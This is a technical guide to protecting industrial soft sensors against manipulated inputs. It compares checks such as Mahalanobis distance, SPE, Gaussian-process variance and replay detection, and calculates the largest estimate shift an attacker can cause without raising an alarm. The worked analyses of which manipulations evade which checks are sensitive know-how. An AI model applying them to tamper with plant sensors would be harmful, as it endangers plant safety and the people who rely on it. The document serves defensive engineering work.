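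An attacker can imitate the ordinary causes of an alarm. A false reading that rises slowly looks like drift, and false readings that keep their usual relations to each other look like a new operating state. The most useful check is to compare the number on the instrument's own display with the number the soft sensor received. If they differ, neither drift nor a new operating state can explain the gap, which leaves a communication fault, a scaling error or tampering. Murguia and Ruths note that malware on the controller can also alter a value after it has arrived correctly, so the engineer should compare the numbers at each stage.

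Funatsu divides the ageing of soft sensors into shifts in the inputs, shifts in the output and changes in the slope between them, each of which can be gradual, rapid or abrupt. A check on the inputs responds only to shifts in the inputs. If a laboratory measurement differs from the estimate and no score has risen, the engineer has to consider a shift in the output, a change in the slope and a manipulation that stays inside the applicability domain.

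### Finding the readings responsible

A contribution plot divides a score among the readings that produced it. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) describes using these plots after an alarm to find the variables responsible. A simple division can mislead, as when the example column's readings are (1.5, 0) and the two trays contribute equally to the squared prediction error, even though only the first reading is nonzero. The contributions are equal because the error depends only on the difference between the two readings.

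Reconstruction gives a clearer answer. For each reading separately, the engineer substitutes the value that minimizes the score and records how far the score falls. With only two thermometers, the cause remains uncertain because either correction would end the alarm at the 99 percent limit of 9.21. Replacing x1 lowers the squared Mahalanobis distance from 11.84 to 0, and replacing x2 lowers it to 2.25.

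The third thermometer makes it possible to tell which reading is wrong. At (1.5, 0, 0), the squared distance is 15.27, above the 99 percent limit of 11.34. Replacing x1 lowers the distance to 0, but replacing either of the others only lowers it to 11.84, still above the limit, so only an error in x1 could explain the alarm by itself. The other two readings are correct but still show contributions of 3.43, an effect engineers call smearing. In a simulation with 15 variables, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) found the one biased sensor by reconstruction, but four others also showed high contributions.

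*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that reconstruction is guaranteed to identify a fault in a single sensor correctly, whereas ordinary contributions are not. However, an attacker may alter more than one sensor. When x1 and x2 falsely read 1.5 and x3 correctly reads 0, replacing x3 lowers the squared distance of 16.07 by 13.70, while replacing either of the others lowers it by 4.23. The largest contribution in the plot therefore belongs to x3, the only thermometer that was not altered. Before anyone recalibrates or disconnects an instrument, the engineer should check whether several of the other readings could be false instead.

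The same method works for Gaussian-process variance and ensemble disagreement. The engineer replaces each reading in turn with the value predicted from the others and recomputes the score.

Such diagnoses often fail in tests on realistic attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used data from two water plants and a simulated chemical process. Their detectors predicted each reading and raised an alarm when the total error was too large. For every detector, the manipulated reading had the largest error in fewer than half the cases and ranked outside the top ten in at least a quarter. Smaller manipulations were harder to trace.

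Timing was part of the problem. In one attack on a chemical sensor, the alarm came more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when the plant had already responded and many other readings had changed. Fung and colleagues got better results from several methods by analysing data from the start of the manipulation. That start is unknown in practice, but it can be roughly estimated as the last time a cumulative sum was at zero. More recent results are also mixed. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the three top-ranked components included none of the manipulated ones in 14 of 36 attacks on one of the same water plants.

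### Responding to an alarm

With a 1.8 percent chance of manipulation, shutting down the plant at every alarm would be unreasonable, but ignoring the alarms would make the check pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this dilemma for computer networks and proposes policies based on waiting before acting. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses warnings of different severity and tests them on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. A soft sensor could likewise have a low limit that prompts a simple check and a higher one that triggers a change in how the plant runs.

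Holding the last estimate is the quickest response and gives someone time to investigate. It is suitable for minutes rather than hours, because the real impurity keeps changing. If the alarm came late, the last estimate may already be false, so the system should hold an estimate from before the score began to rise.

Falling back to a simpler model keeps an estimate available, but this helps against tampering only if the simpler model uses different inputs. In the example column, the model that uses only x3 could take over after someone has checked the x3 thermometer.

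A laboratory sample provides evidence that does not depend on the suspect readings. Someone must take it promptly, because a sample taken after the manipulation ends will not show it. The engineer should save the received readings and the instruments' own values at the same time.

The most direct way to limit the damage is to remove the estimate from automatic control. The joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies recommends mechanisms for returning a process to traditional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for when to use them. At a plant like Oita, operators could restore the purity margin that the soft sensor had allowed them to give up, which would keep the product within its limit while they investigated. The switch needs testing, since a sudden change in steam flow can upset a column.

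An attacker can exploit these responses by provoking alarms on purpose. The aim may be to raise the plant's operating costs or to force it onto a fallback that is easier to manipulate. After repeated alarms, staff may also start to ignore them, or an engineer may raise the limit. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars that an alarm during normal working hours attracts less attention because the staff are used to false ones.

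The fallback should therefore be safe and affordable to run for days, and no alarm should trigger an automatic action that could cause harm. If false alarms occur independently at an average of one a week, five or more would occur in only about one week in 270, so a burst of that size suggests a common cause. The engineer should look for that cause before raising the limit, even if each alarm seems harmless by itself.

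## Testing against manipulation that ignores the checks

An engineer can test what a check detects by deliberately altering clean records. The third block of records is suitable because it was not used to set the limits. Every altered row has an original, so the engineer can compute exactly how much each change shifts the estimate. The first tests should use changes chosen without regard to the warning scores. An informed attacker could make the same changes, so a check that misses them will fail against that attacker too.

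### Detection rate at each size of shift

The most useful result is a curve of detection rate against estimate shift at a fixed false-alarm rate. For Mahalanobis distance in the example column, a formula gives this curve. Adding a constant change a to normally distributed readings turns the chi-squared distribution of D² into a noncentral one, with noncentrality

λ = aᵀ S⁻¹ a.

A change of b in x1 alone gives λ = b²/0.19 and a shift of 0.05b. The same change in both readings gives λ = 0.2b²/0.19 and a shift of 0.1b. The table shows the detection rates at the limit of 9.21, where the false-alarm rate is 1 percent.

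| Estimate shift | Changing x1 only | Changing x1 and x2 equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 points | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 points | 29% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 points | 95% | 4% |
| 0.2 points | nearly 100% | 22% |
| 0.3 points | nearly 100% | 58% |

A single accuracy figure would not show these differences. In a test set with equal numbers of clean and altered rows and a shift of 0.1 points, accuracy would be 97 percent if the attacker changed only x1 and 52 percent if the attacker changed both readings. If one row in 1,000 were altered, a check that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate.

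In a nonlinear soft sensor, the shift also depends on the operating point, so the engineer should group the altered rows by the shift they produce.

A reasonable test plan includes a bias on one input, slow drift, a frozen reading, a replay of old values, and small perturbations computed to cause prediction errors. Each manipulation should start at many different times, so that the tests cover different plant states. With 100 independent starts, a detection rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The engineer should also record how long each manipulation lasts before the first alarm.

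Altered records can't show how the plant would respond to a false estimate. At Oita, for example, a false estimate would change the steam flow, which would then change the true temperatures. Testing this requires a simulator that includes the controller. Such tests are rare in the related field of predicting when machines will fail. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan maintenance, no earlier work had followed an attack on such a prediction through to the maintenance decision.

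### A bias on one reading

The engineer should alter each input in turn, in both directions and by several amounts, because a model may depend much more on some inputs than on others. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) describes an attack that misled industrial fault classifiers by changing a single variable, chosen so that the altered samples did not stand out to a person looking at a lower-dimensional plot. An operator watching such a plot therefore cannot replace a numerical limit.

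Comparing the input checks with a simple limit on the estimate itself would also be useful. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) examined four neural networks that stand in for slow simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear reactors. Every successful attack on a single input gave outputs within three standard deviations of normal, so the usual output alarm missed all of them. When the attacks changed three or more inputs, the alarm missed at most 28 percent of them.

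In the example column, a bias of 3 on x1 shifts the estimate by 0.15 points. This is about 1.5 standard deviations of the estimate's normal variation, so a three-standard-deviation limit on the estimate would usually miss it. The Mahalanobis check would detect it almost every time.

### Drift and frozen readings

For slow drift, the most informative result is how far the estimate has shifted by the first alarm. The test has to include any automatic updating that will run in the plant. If x1 drifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a day, it reads 3 standard deviations too high after 30 days, and a check with a fixed mean then raises an alarm at almost every reading.

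Now suppose the software recalculates the mean every day from the past week's readings. The mean then follows the drift with an average lag of about 3.5 days, so x1 appears only 0.35 too high however long the drift continues. About 3 percent of readings raise an alarm, compared with 1 percent in normal operation, even though the shift in the estimate keeps growing.

A frozen reading does no harm until the plant's operating conditions change. If x1 freezes at 0, the Mahalanobis distance check raises an alarm only when x2 is more than 1.32 from its mean, which happens for 19 percent of readings. If both thermometers freeze at 0, the distance is zero and the check never raises an alarm. A separate rule that counts identical values in a row would detect both cases, since real thermometer readings contain noise.

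### Replay of old readings

Replay means sending recorded readings in place of current ones. Suppose the true readings are (2, 2) and an attacker replays old readings of (0, 0). The estimate falls from 2.2 to 2.0 percent, but the check's score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, also falls, from 4.21 to zero.

Replayed rows that were recorded complete in normal operation raise alarms at the false-alarm rate, because they are normal readings. With a 1 percent limit, the checks therefore detect 1 percent of replayed rows, however large the shift in the estimate. The same applies to Gaussian-process variance and ensemble disagreement when they use only the current readings. In the example column, replaying rows from random times would shift the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which is larger than its normal variation.

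An attacker who can replay only some of the readings is easier to detect. If old values of x1 arrive with current values of x2, about 35 percent of the rows trigger an alarm, because the old and current temperatures are unrelated. The third thermometer also helps detect replays. If the attacker replays zeros for x1 and x2 while x3 correctly reads 2, the squared distance of the three readings is 27.1, well above the 99 percent limit of 11.34.

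Checks that compare readings over time can detect replays that checks on a single row miss. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) classifies detectors for industrial control systems by whether they test spatial consistency (agreement between sensors) and temporal consistency (agreement with earlier readings). One of its examples is predicting the level of a water tank from the previous level, the inflow and the outflow. A complete replay preserves the agreement between sensors, so the warning scores described so far are unlikely to detect it.

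Temporal checks can also miss a replay, because the readings jump only when it begins or ends. If readings of x1 one minute apart have a correlation of 0.95, a typical change from one minute to the next is about 0.32. A sudden fall from 2 to 0 is more than six times as large, so a limit on the rate of change would detect it. But if the attacker happens to start the replay when the column is close to its recorded state, there may be no jump to detect. The test should therefore include some replays that start from matching readings.

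Gaussian processes can help detect replay if they predict what should happen next. On a vehicle with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, a Gaussian process can predict how far the vehicle should have moved since the last scan, with an uncertainty band. A replayed scan places the vehicle where it was several seconds ago, so its apparent movement can fall outside the band.

Another option is to use information that the attacker hasn't changed. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) combines Gaussian processes with camera images to detect false data from industrial robots. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) embed identifying patterns, called watermarks, in signals to distinguish replay attacks from sensor faults.

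### Small perturbations computed to mislead the model

An attacker who knows the soft sensor but ignores the checks can calculate which small changes move the estimate most. If each of the two readings in the example column can change by at most 0.5, raising both by 0.5 produces the largest upward shift. This raises the estimate by 0.05 points, and the check detects it only 1.7 percent of the time, even though the attacker did not try to avoid detection.

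The result depends on the soft sensor's formula. If the formula subtracted 0.05 x2 instead of adding it, the most misleading change would raise x1 and lower x2. The shift would still be 0.05 points, but the change would break the relation between the trays, and the detection rate would be 27 percent. Detection rates for computed perturbations can therefore differ widely between plants, even with the same attack and check.

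Most published attacks on soft sensors use perturbations of this type against neural networks. Guo and colleagues cite seven papers. Kong and Ge attacked the output directly in 2022, and Yin, Zhuo and Ge published attacks that transfer between industrial models in 2023. Chen, Zhu and He proposed two "mirror output" attacks in 2024. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues used diffusion models, generative models best known for making images, to create attacks with several targets.

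The other three papers come from Guo's group. One, *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), studies a soft sensor for growing silicon crystals. The attack reuses information from earlier steps of its search so that the altered inputs mislead other models more reliably. The defence trains the soft sensor on features that the altered and original samples share.

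### A detector combined with a hardened soft sensor

Guo and colleagues published a two-part defence in September 2026. They note that existing detectors generally miss small perturbations, so their own detector handles only larger ones. The small ones go to a soft sensor that they trained on similar examples to make it more robust. They tested the defence against four attacks on a soft sensor that estimates a rotor's thermal deformation.

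The table gives their detection results for the larger perturbations. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is a calculation from the other three. If A is the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall, the share of altered samples in the test set is

π = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P),

and the false-alarm rate is πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)). This assumes that all three measures describe the same test set.

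| Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 99.63% | 98.95% | 99.45% | 0.3% |
| HGAA (reuses earlier search steps) | 98.76% | 97.55% | 98.30% | 1.0% |
| KGAA (uses process knowledge) | 99.21% | 98.40% | 98.95% | 0.7% |
| KAGAN (uses a generative network) | 98.42% | 97.10% | 97.95% | 1.4% |

These detection rates are high and the false-alarm rates are reasonable, but the calculation also implies that 23 to 32 percent of the test samples were altered. If only one sample in 1,000 were altered, just 7 to 24 percent of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

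The detector tests consistency in two directions and does not use predictive uncertainty, so its success is not evidence that a limit on variance or disagreement would work. The four attacks target the soft sensor, and none in the reported results is also designed to evade the detector, so the results are best read as covering an attacker who does not know about the detector.

The small perturbations raised the original soft sensor's mean absolute error by 8 to 36 percent, depending on the attack. HGAA raised it the most, from 0.0329 to 0.0446. The hardened soft sensor had an error of 0.0136 on the same altered samples, compared with 0.0267 after standard adversarial training. Its error on normal samples was 0.0338, almost the same as the original's.

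Surprisingly, the hardened soft sensor was more accurate on altered samples than on normal ones for all four attacks. Mean absolute error can't explain this result, but comparing the sensor's estimates for each altered sample and its original would isolate the effect of the manipulation.

### Gaussian-process uncertainty on altered inputs

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, ran an early test of Gaussian-process uncertainty, although on classifiers of spam, malware and handwritten digits rather than soft sensors. They rejected an input if the model's internal output or its variance fell outside the central 95 percent of values for ordinary inputs. The table shows the share of inputs they rejected when an attack computed on the Gaussian process changed every feature by a fixed amount.

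| Task | Unaltered | Change of 0.01 | Change of 0.1 | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 3.6% | 44.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 11.0% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check worked well on spam and on large changes to the digits 1 and 9, but it could miss many harmful changes. At a change of 0.2, the classifier for 1 and 9 was right only 51 percent of the time, about as often as guessing, yet the check rejected only 32 percent of the images.

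Many of the smallest changes did not alter the classification, so a low rejection rate for them is not necessarily a failure. Reporting a soft sensor's detection rate against the size of the input change has the same problem, because some input changes may barely affect the estimate. This is another reason to report detection against the estimate shift instead.

On malware, the check rejected fewer altered files than ordinary ones. The model's average output fell from 0.31 for ordinary files to 0.0009 for files altered by 0.1. The altered files were probably so far from the training data that the output returned to its prior mean of zero, which lay inside the accepted range. For the digits 3 and 8, the average output was already about a hundred-millionth on ordinary images. This resembles saturation, which an engineer can look for by checking whether the variance is already near its maximum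 on ordinary inputs.

The most troubling result came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest effective change in Euclidean distance. On the spam and digit tasks, the check rejected at most 0.2 percent of these inputs, a smaller share than it rejected of the unaltered ones. When Grosse and colleagues computed the changes on a neural network that imitated a Gaussian-process model, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 53 and 62 percent. The changes were small enough to leave the uncertainty scores within their normal range, even though the attack was not designed to keep uncertainty low.

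Grosse and colleagues did not optimise their limits, and they left the study of attackers who adapt to the check to later work. They also used a two-sided interval on both output and variance rather than an upper limit on variance alone, so their percentages do not carry over to a soft sensor.

### Domain limits on predictions of engine life

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) come closer to an industrial test of applicability-domain limits in *DODEM*. They used models that predict the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines from sensor readings. They calculated 37 features from short windows of readings, including averages, ranges and measures of irregularity, and trained a one-class SVM and the local outlier factor on clean data. They then altered randomly chosen test samples with a standard attack and measured how well each method detected them.

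The local outlier factor had an average F2 score of 89 percent, while the one-class SVM reached at most 63 percent. With P for precision and R for recall, the score is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight than precision. On one of the four data sets, the score for the local outlier factor fell from 98 percent when a fifth of the samples were altered to 78 percent when 1 percent were. Gungor and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of recognising rare attacks.

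The F2 score can fall when a smaller share of samples is altered, even if detection does not get worse. Suppose a detector finds every altered sample and has a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent. Its F2 score would be 99 percent if a fifth of the samples were altered but 78 percent if 1 percent were, because false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms. Reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately would avoid mistaking this drop for worse detection.

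The scores are also likely to be optimistic. Gungor and colleagues report the best result among six settings for each method, but an engineer has to choose a setting before any attack occurs. Altering scattered samples may also cause sudden changes within a window, which are easier to detect than a steady manipulation. The local outlier factor reached 100 percent on the simplest data set but only 80 percent on the one with the most operating and fault conditions. A plant with several feeds and products may be more like the second data set.

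### The gap in direct evidence

There appears to be no published test of Gaussian-process variance, ensemble disagreement or an applicability-domain limit on deliberately manipulated soft sensor inputs. Studies of sensor faults provide some relevant evidence. For example, *Banks of Gaussian Process Sensor Models for Fault Detection* (Ivan and Ivan, 2023) uses Gaussian process models of wastewater sensor readings to detect faults. Since the scores depend only on the readings, results for a bias, a drift or a frozen reading apply whether the cause is a fault or manipulation. Results for one faulty sensor provide little evidence about replay or about an attacker who changes several readings together.

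The indirect evidence supports using these scores to detect large changes, particularly those that break the usual relations between readings. It gives much less reason to expect them to detect small computed perturbations, and a complete replay of normal readings will pass as often as ordinary data does. The evidence does not provide a detection rate for a particular plant. An engineer has to measure that by altering the plant's own records and testing them with the installed soft sensor and the limits that will be in use.

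## Calculating the largest shift the checks can miss

For a linear soft sensor with a limit on Mahalanobis distance, a short calculation gives the largest undetected shift, which is the furthest the estimate can move while every warning score stays below its limit. The size of this shift depends mainly on which readings the attacker controls. The calculation covers every possible manipulation, whereas tests on altered records cover only those the engineer thought to try.

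### The worst-case question

Let x₀ be the true readings and x the readings that reach the soft sensor. The engineer wants to know how large |f(x) − f(x₀)| can become if x passes every check and differs from x₀ only in the readings the attacker controls.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* studies a similar problem for detectors that predict each instrument's reading from the others. The attacker in that paper knows the whole system, can alter a limited number of sensors, and wants to push one critical reading as high or as low as possible without raising an alarm. With a soft sensor, the attacker would target the estimate instead. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is much easier for a linear soft sensor. If an attacker could alter any three of 23 inputs, an analyst would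 have 1,771 combinations to check, and the formulas below give the largest shift for each one directly.

Control engineers have other measures of how strongly a detector responds to a disturbance. In *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems*, Dong, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call the conventional measures ill-posed for deliberately crafted attacks. They describe an existing alternative that accounts for both damage and detectability by calculating the greatest loss a stealthy attack can cause.

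### Control of every input

Write the soft sensor as f(x) = f₀ + bᵀ(x − μ), where b contains the coefficients and f₀ is the estimate at the mean readings μ. As before, S is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If c is the limit on squared Mahalanobis distance, the readings that pass satisfy

(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ c.

These readings form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Substituting z = S^(−1/2)(x − μ) turns the ellipse into a ball, so the condition becomes ‖z‖² ≤ c. The distance of the estimate from its mean becomes

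f(x) − f₀ = (S^(1/2) b)ᵀ z.

A product of this kind is largest when z points in the same direction as S^(1/2)b, and it then equals the product of their lengths. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for which eCampusOntario's *Cauchy-Schwartz Inequality* gives a short proof. The result is

|f(x) − f₀| ≤ √(c bᵀSb).

An attacker who controls every input can set the estimate to any value in this range, including both ends. Since bᵀSb is the variance of the estimate in normal operation, the range extends √c standard deviations on either side of the estimate's mean.

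In the example column, c is 9.21 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0975 percentage points, so the largest shift from average conditions is √9.21 × 0.0975, or 0.296 points. The estimate can lie anywhere from 1.704 to 2.296 percent.

This range stays the same whatever the true readings are, but the shift does not. If the true readings are (2, 2), the correct estimate is 2.2 percent, and the attacker can lower it by 0.496 points but raise it by only 0.096. In general, the largest shift is

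|bᵀ(x₀ − μ)| + √(c bᵀSb),

which averages 0.374 points over normal operation in the example. For a controller like the one at Oita, which holds the impurity just below an upper limit, the check allows the largest false reductions when the impurity is highest. Manipulation can even prevent an alarm that the true readings would have raised. True readings of (4, 4) have a squared distance of 16.8 and should raise an alarm, but the attacker can replace them with readings that pass and lower the estimate by 0.696 points.

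Monitoring more inputs lets an attacker who controls all of them move the estimate further without raising an alarm. With 23 inputs, c is 41.6 at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so the estimate can move 6.4 standard deviations from its mean. A 99 percent limit on the estimate itself would allow only 2.58.

### Control of some inputs

Now divide the readings into those the attacker controls, x_A, and those that remain true, x_F. For normally distributed inputs, the true readings predict the controlled ones with mean m and covariance V:

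m = μ_A + S_AF S_FF⁻¹ (x_F − μ_F)

V = S_AA − S_AF S_FF⁻¹ S_FA.

V is the conditional covariance, the variation that remains in the controlled readings once the others are known. The squared Mahalanobis distance then splits into two parts,

D²(x) = D_F² + (x_A − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x_A − m),

where D_F² is the squared distance of the true readings alone. The attacker cannot change D_F², so only c − D_F² of the limit is left for the controlled readings. Repeating the earlier argument shows that the estimate must stay within

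√((c − D_F²) b_Aᵀ V b_A)

of its value at x_A = m. If D_F² exceeds c, the check raises an alarm whatever the attacker does.

If the attacker controls only x1 in the example column and both true readings are 0, then D_F² is 0, V is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the largest shift is 0.05 × √(9.21 × 0.19), or 0.066 points. The table gives the largest shift for other correlations, also starting from average conditions.

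| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Attacker controls both | Attacker controls x1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.215 points | 0.152 points |
| 0.9 | 0.296 points | 0.066 points |
| 0.99 | 0.303 points | 0.021 points |

The more strongly two thermometers' readings are correlated, the less an attacker can alter one alone without being detected, but the correlation does not stop an attacker from altering both together. At a correlation of 0.99, an attacker who controls both thermometers can cause an undetected shift 14 times as large as an attacker who controls only one.

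The largest shift possible with full access still depends on the soft sensor's formula. If the formula subtracted 0.05 x2 instead of adding it, an attacker with full access could shift the estimate by only 0.068 points at a correlation of 0.9, because the estimate would hardly vary in normal operation. The limit would still be 3.03 standard deviations of the estimate.

The second thermometer also gives more protection when the column is far from average. At true readings of (2, 2), x2 alone accounts for 4 of the 9.21 and predicts an x1 of about 1.8. An attacker who controls only x1 can lower the estimate by at most 0.060 points, compared with 0.496 for one who controls both.

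Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence in noisy linear systems*, set the damage that a constant bias on the unsecured sensors must cause, find the bias that is hardest to detect, and then tune the estimator to make that bias easier to detect. Their measure of detectability is closely related to Mahalanobis distance. Applied to the example column, the same approach shows that raising both readings equally is the hardest constant bias to detect for any given shift. The detection rates in the previous section, 4 percent at a shift of 0.1 points and 58 percent at 0.3 points, are therefore the lowest possible for a constant bias. An attacker who replaces the readings instead of adding to them can avoid detection more easily, because natural variation no longer pushes some readings over the limit. Replacement can hold the estimate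 0.296 points from its mean without raising any alarm.

### Comparing the input checks

The largest shift that can go undetected is very different for the other input checks. In the table, the true readings are (0, 0), each individual limit is set at 99 percent, and only one type of check is applied at a time. The mutual prediction check predicts each thermometer's reading from the other's and allows the actual reading to differ from the prediction by up to 1.12.

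| Check | Attacker controls both | Attacker controls x1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each reading | 0.258 points | 0.129 points |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.296 points | 0.066 points |
| T², one component | 0.251 points | 0.251 points |
| SPE | no limit | 0.058 points |
| Mutual prediction | 1.12 points | 0.056 points |

SPE and mutual prediction are the strictest checks when one thermometer is false, but the weakest when both are. If both readings rise equally, SPE stays at zero. The mutual predictions rise with the false readings, so the mutual prediction check raises no alarm until both readings are more than 11 standard deviations above their means. An engineer who tested these checks only by altering one instrument at a time would choose the two that protect least against an attacker with full access.

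T² has the opposite weakness because, in this example, it depends only on x1 + x2, as the estimate does. It therefore limits the estimate to the same range whichever readings the attacker controls. Using T² and SPE together, with a 99.5 percent limit on each, would allow a shift of up to 0.274 points with full access and 0.063 with control of x1. Both are slightly less than Mahalanobis distance allows at about the same overall false-alarm rate.

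### How much a lower limit helps

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes the damage an attack can do as a function of the alarm limit. For Mahalanobis distance, the largest undetected shift from average conditions is proportional to the square root of the limit c, so lowering the limit enough to reduce the shift substantially causes many more false alarms. Halving the 0.296 points in the example would require a limit of 2.30, which 32 percent of ordinary readings exceed. Raising the limit to 18.44 reduces false alarms from 101 a week to one and increases the shift to only 0.419 points.

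Some estimators carry information from one reading to the next, so a false reading can affect later estimates. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied an estimator that predicts each measurement and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit ν. Their attacker can replace every measurement. They bound the estimation error by

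G_d ε_d + G_a ν,

where ε_d is the largest natural disturbance, and G_d and G_a measure how strongly the disturbance and the attack affect the error. The bound holds for every attack that stays below the limit, and it falls in a straight line as ν falls. It requires a stable process. If the process is unstable, an attacker can make the error grow without limit and still avoid an alarm.

Stafström and colleagues also considered a limit high enough to prevent all false alarms. At that limit, their error bound under attack is at least as large as the bound in normal operation, and rarely equal to it. They conclude that an engineer may have to accept some false alarms to guarantee that attacks don't raise the error bound above its normal level.

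### Limits on variance and disagreement

The largest shift has no equally simple formula for Gaussian-process variance or ensemble disagreement. Both scores depend only on the reported readings and the trained model, so an attacker with full access can still report any state whose score is below the limit. The largest shift is then the distance from the correct estimate to the furthest estimate that any of those states produces.

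A useful alarm limit must pass most normal operation, so the states that pass include most of the estimates the plant normally produces. For any type of soft sensor, the engineer can get a lower bound on the largest missed shift by subtracting the lowest estimate from the highest among the clean records that raise no alarm. An attacker with full access could cause a shift of that size, and readings outside the records might allow a larger one.

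For example, in the two-point Gaussian process from the earlier section, only inputs within about 0.3 of a training input pass a variance limit of 0.1. For these inputs, the estimate is either between −0.06 and 0.12 or between 0.92 and 0.99. The largest undetected shift from a true input of 0 is therefore the 0.99 found earlier, and lowering the limit to 0.02 would hardly change it.

For a linear soft sensor with least-squares or linear-kernel variance, the result is exactly the same as for Mahalanobis distance. It is roughly the same for the disagreement among bootstrapped linear models.

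If the attacker controls only some of the readings, the largest shift must be calculated numerically. For one controlled reading, the engineer can hold the others at their true values, evaluate the score and the estimate over a fine grid of values for that reading, and record the largest shift in the estimate that passes the check. The engineer should repeat this for many true states from the clean records, since the result may vary between them. If a long length scale makes the variance insensitive to a mismatch between readings, an attacker with partial access may get a much larger shift past the variance check than past a Mahalanobis distance check.

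### Small changes to each reading

Sometimes an attacker can alter every reading but only slightly, for example because operators compare the received values with the instruments' displays. If reading j can change by at most η_j, the shift of a linear soft sensor is at most

Σ |b_j| η_j.

In the example column, changes of up to 0.1 in each reading can shift the estimate by at most 0.01 points. Small changes add up when there are many inputs. If there were 23 readings, each with a coefficient of 0.05, the same changes could shift the estimate by up to 0.115 points.

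In a nonlinear soft sensor, the local slope replaces the coefficients. The slope at the true input gives only a first approximation, because the model may be steeper nearby. A safe bound uses the steepest slope in the region the altered readings can reach. The table shows both calculations for the two-point Gaussian process at a true input of 0.

| Largest change in the input | Shift predicted from the slope at 0 | Actual largest shift | Bound from the steepest slope |
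|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The three figures are close together for the small change, but the slope at 0 predicts only half the actual shift for the large one. A warning score adds little protection against the small change because the variance rises only from 0.010 to 0.019. Grosse and colleagues found a similarly weak response to altered digit images, which raised the variance of one type of Gaussian-process model by at most 0.0005.

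The steepest slope is hard to find when there are many inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for proving how far a Gaussian process's estimate can move within a chosen region around an input. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on the estimate over the region, then divides the region into smaller parts and repeats the calculation until the bounds are as close together as the user wants. The bounds are valid even if the user stops early. The method handles regression and most common kernels, but the experiments used spam and image classifiers.

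A search for damaging changes can miss the worst one, so the largest shift it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The method of Patanè and colleagues gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two shows how much uncertainty remains.

The engineer can also calculate such a bound while the plant is running, without knowing the true readings. If no reading j has changed by more than η_j, each true reading lies within η_j of the received one. The shift is then at most the largest difference between the current estimate and the estimate from any set of readings within those limits. The bound relies entirely on η_j, so the engineer needs a reason to believe that larger changes are impossible or would be noticed.

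### Testing the assumptions

The calculations assume that the attacker knows the soft sensor, the scores and their limits. An attacker with full access but without this knowledge can still cause a large shift by replaying recorded inputs. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* points out that replay requires no knowledge of the plant, controller or detector. In the example column, about one in 44 recorded rows has an estimate at least two standard deviations below the mean. Replaying such a row under average conditions would lower the estimate by at least 0.195 points, two-thirds of the maximum.

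Seeing the current readings matters more to an attacker who can alter only some of them, because the range of values that passes the check depends on the others. An attacker who controls x1 and can see that x2 is 0 can raise x1 to 1.32 without an alarm. If the attacker holds x1 at 1.32 without seeing x2, the check raises an alarm at 51 percent of readings. Encrypting the readings that an attacker cannot alter may therefore help protect the ones the attacker can alter.

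Full access also means being able to change all the readings at the same time. Suppose the attacker tries to move both thermometers from 0 to 2.96, but the false value of x1 arrives a minute before that of x2. For that minute, the squared distance is 46, five times the limit. Poor timing exposes only large steps, though, and an attacker may have no timing problem if both thermometers are on the same input module.

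The calculation also assumes that each score depends only on the current readings and has a fixed limit. A cumulative sum or a limit on the rate of change would restrict the attacker further, but adaptive limits can allow larger shifts. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) calculates its limits from recorded normal operation in short windows, so they widen during a disturbance and tighten afterwards. If a soft sensor's limit c quadrupled during a disturbance, the largest shift from average conditions would double. The engineer should therefore repeat the calculation with the widest limit the software can set.

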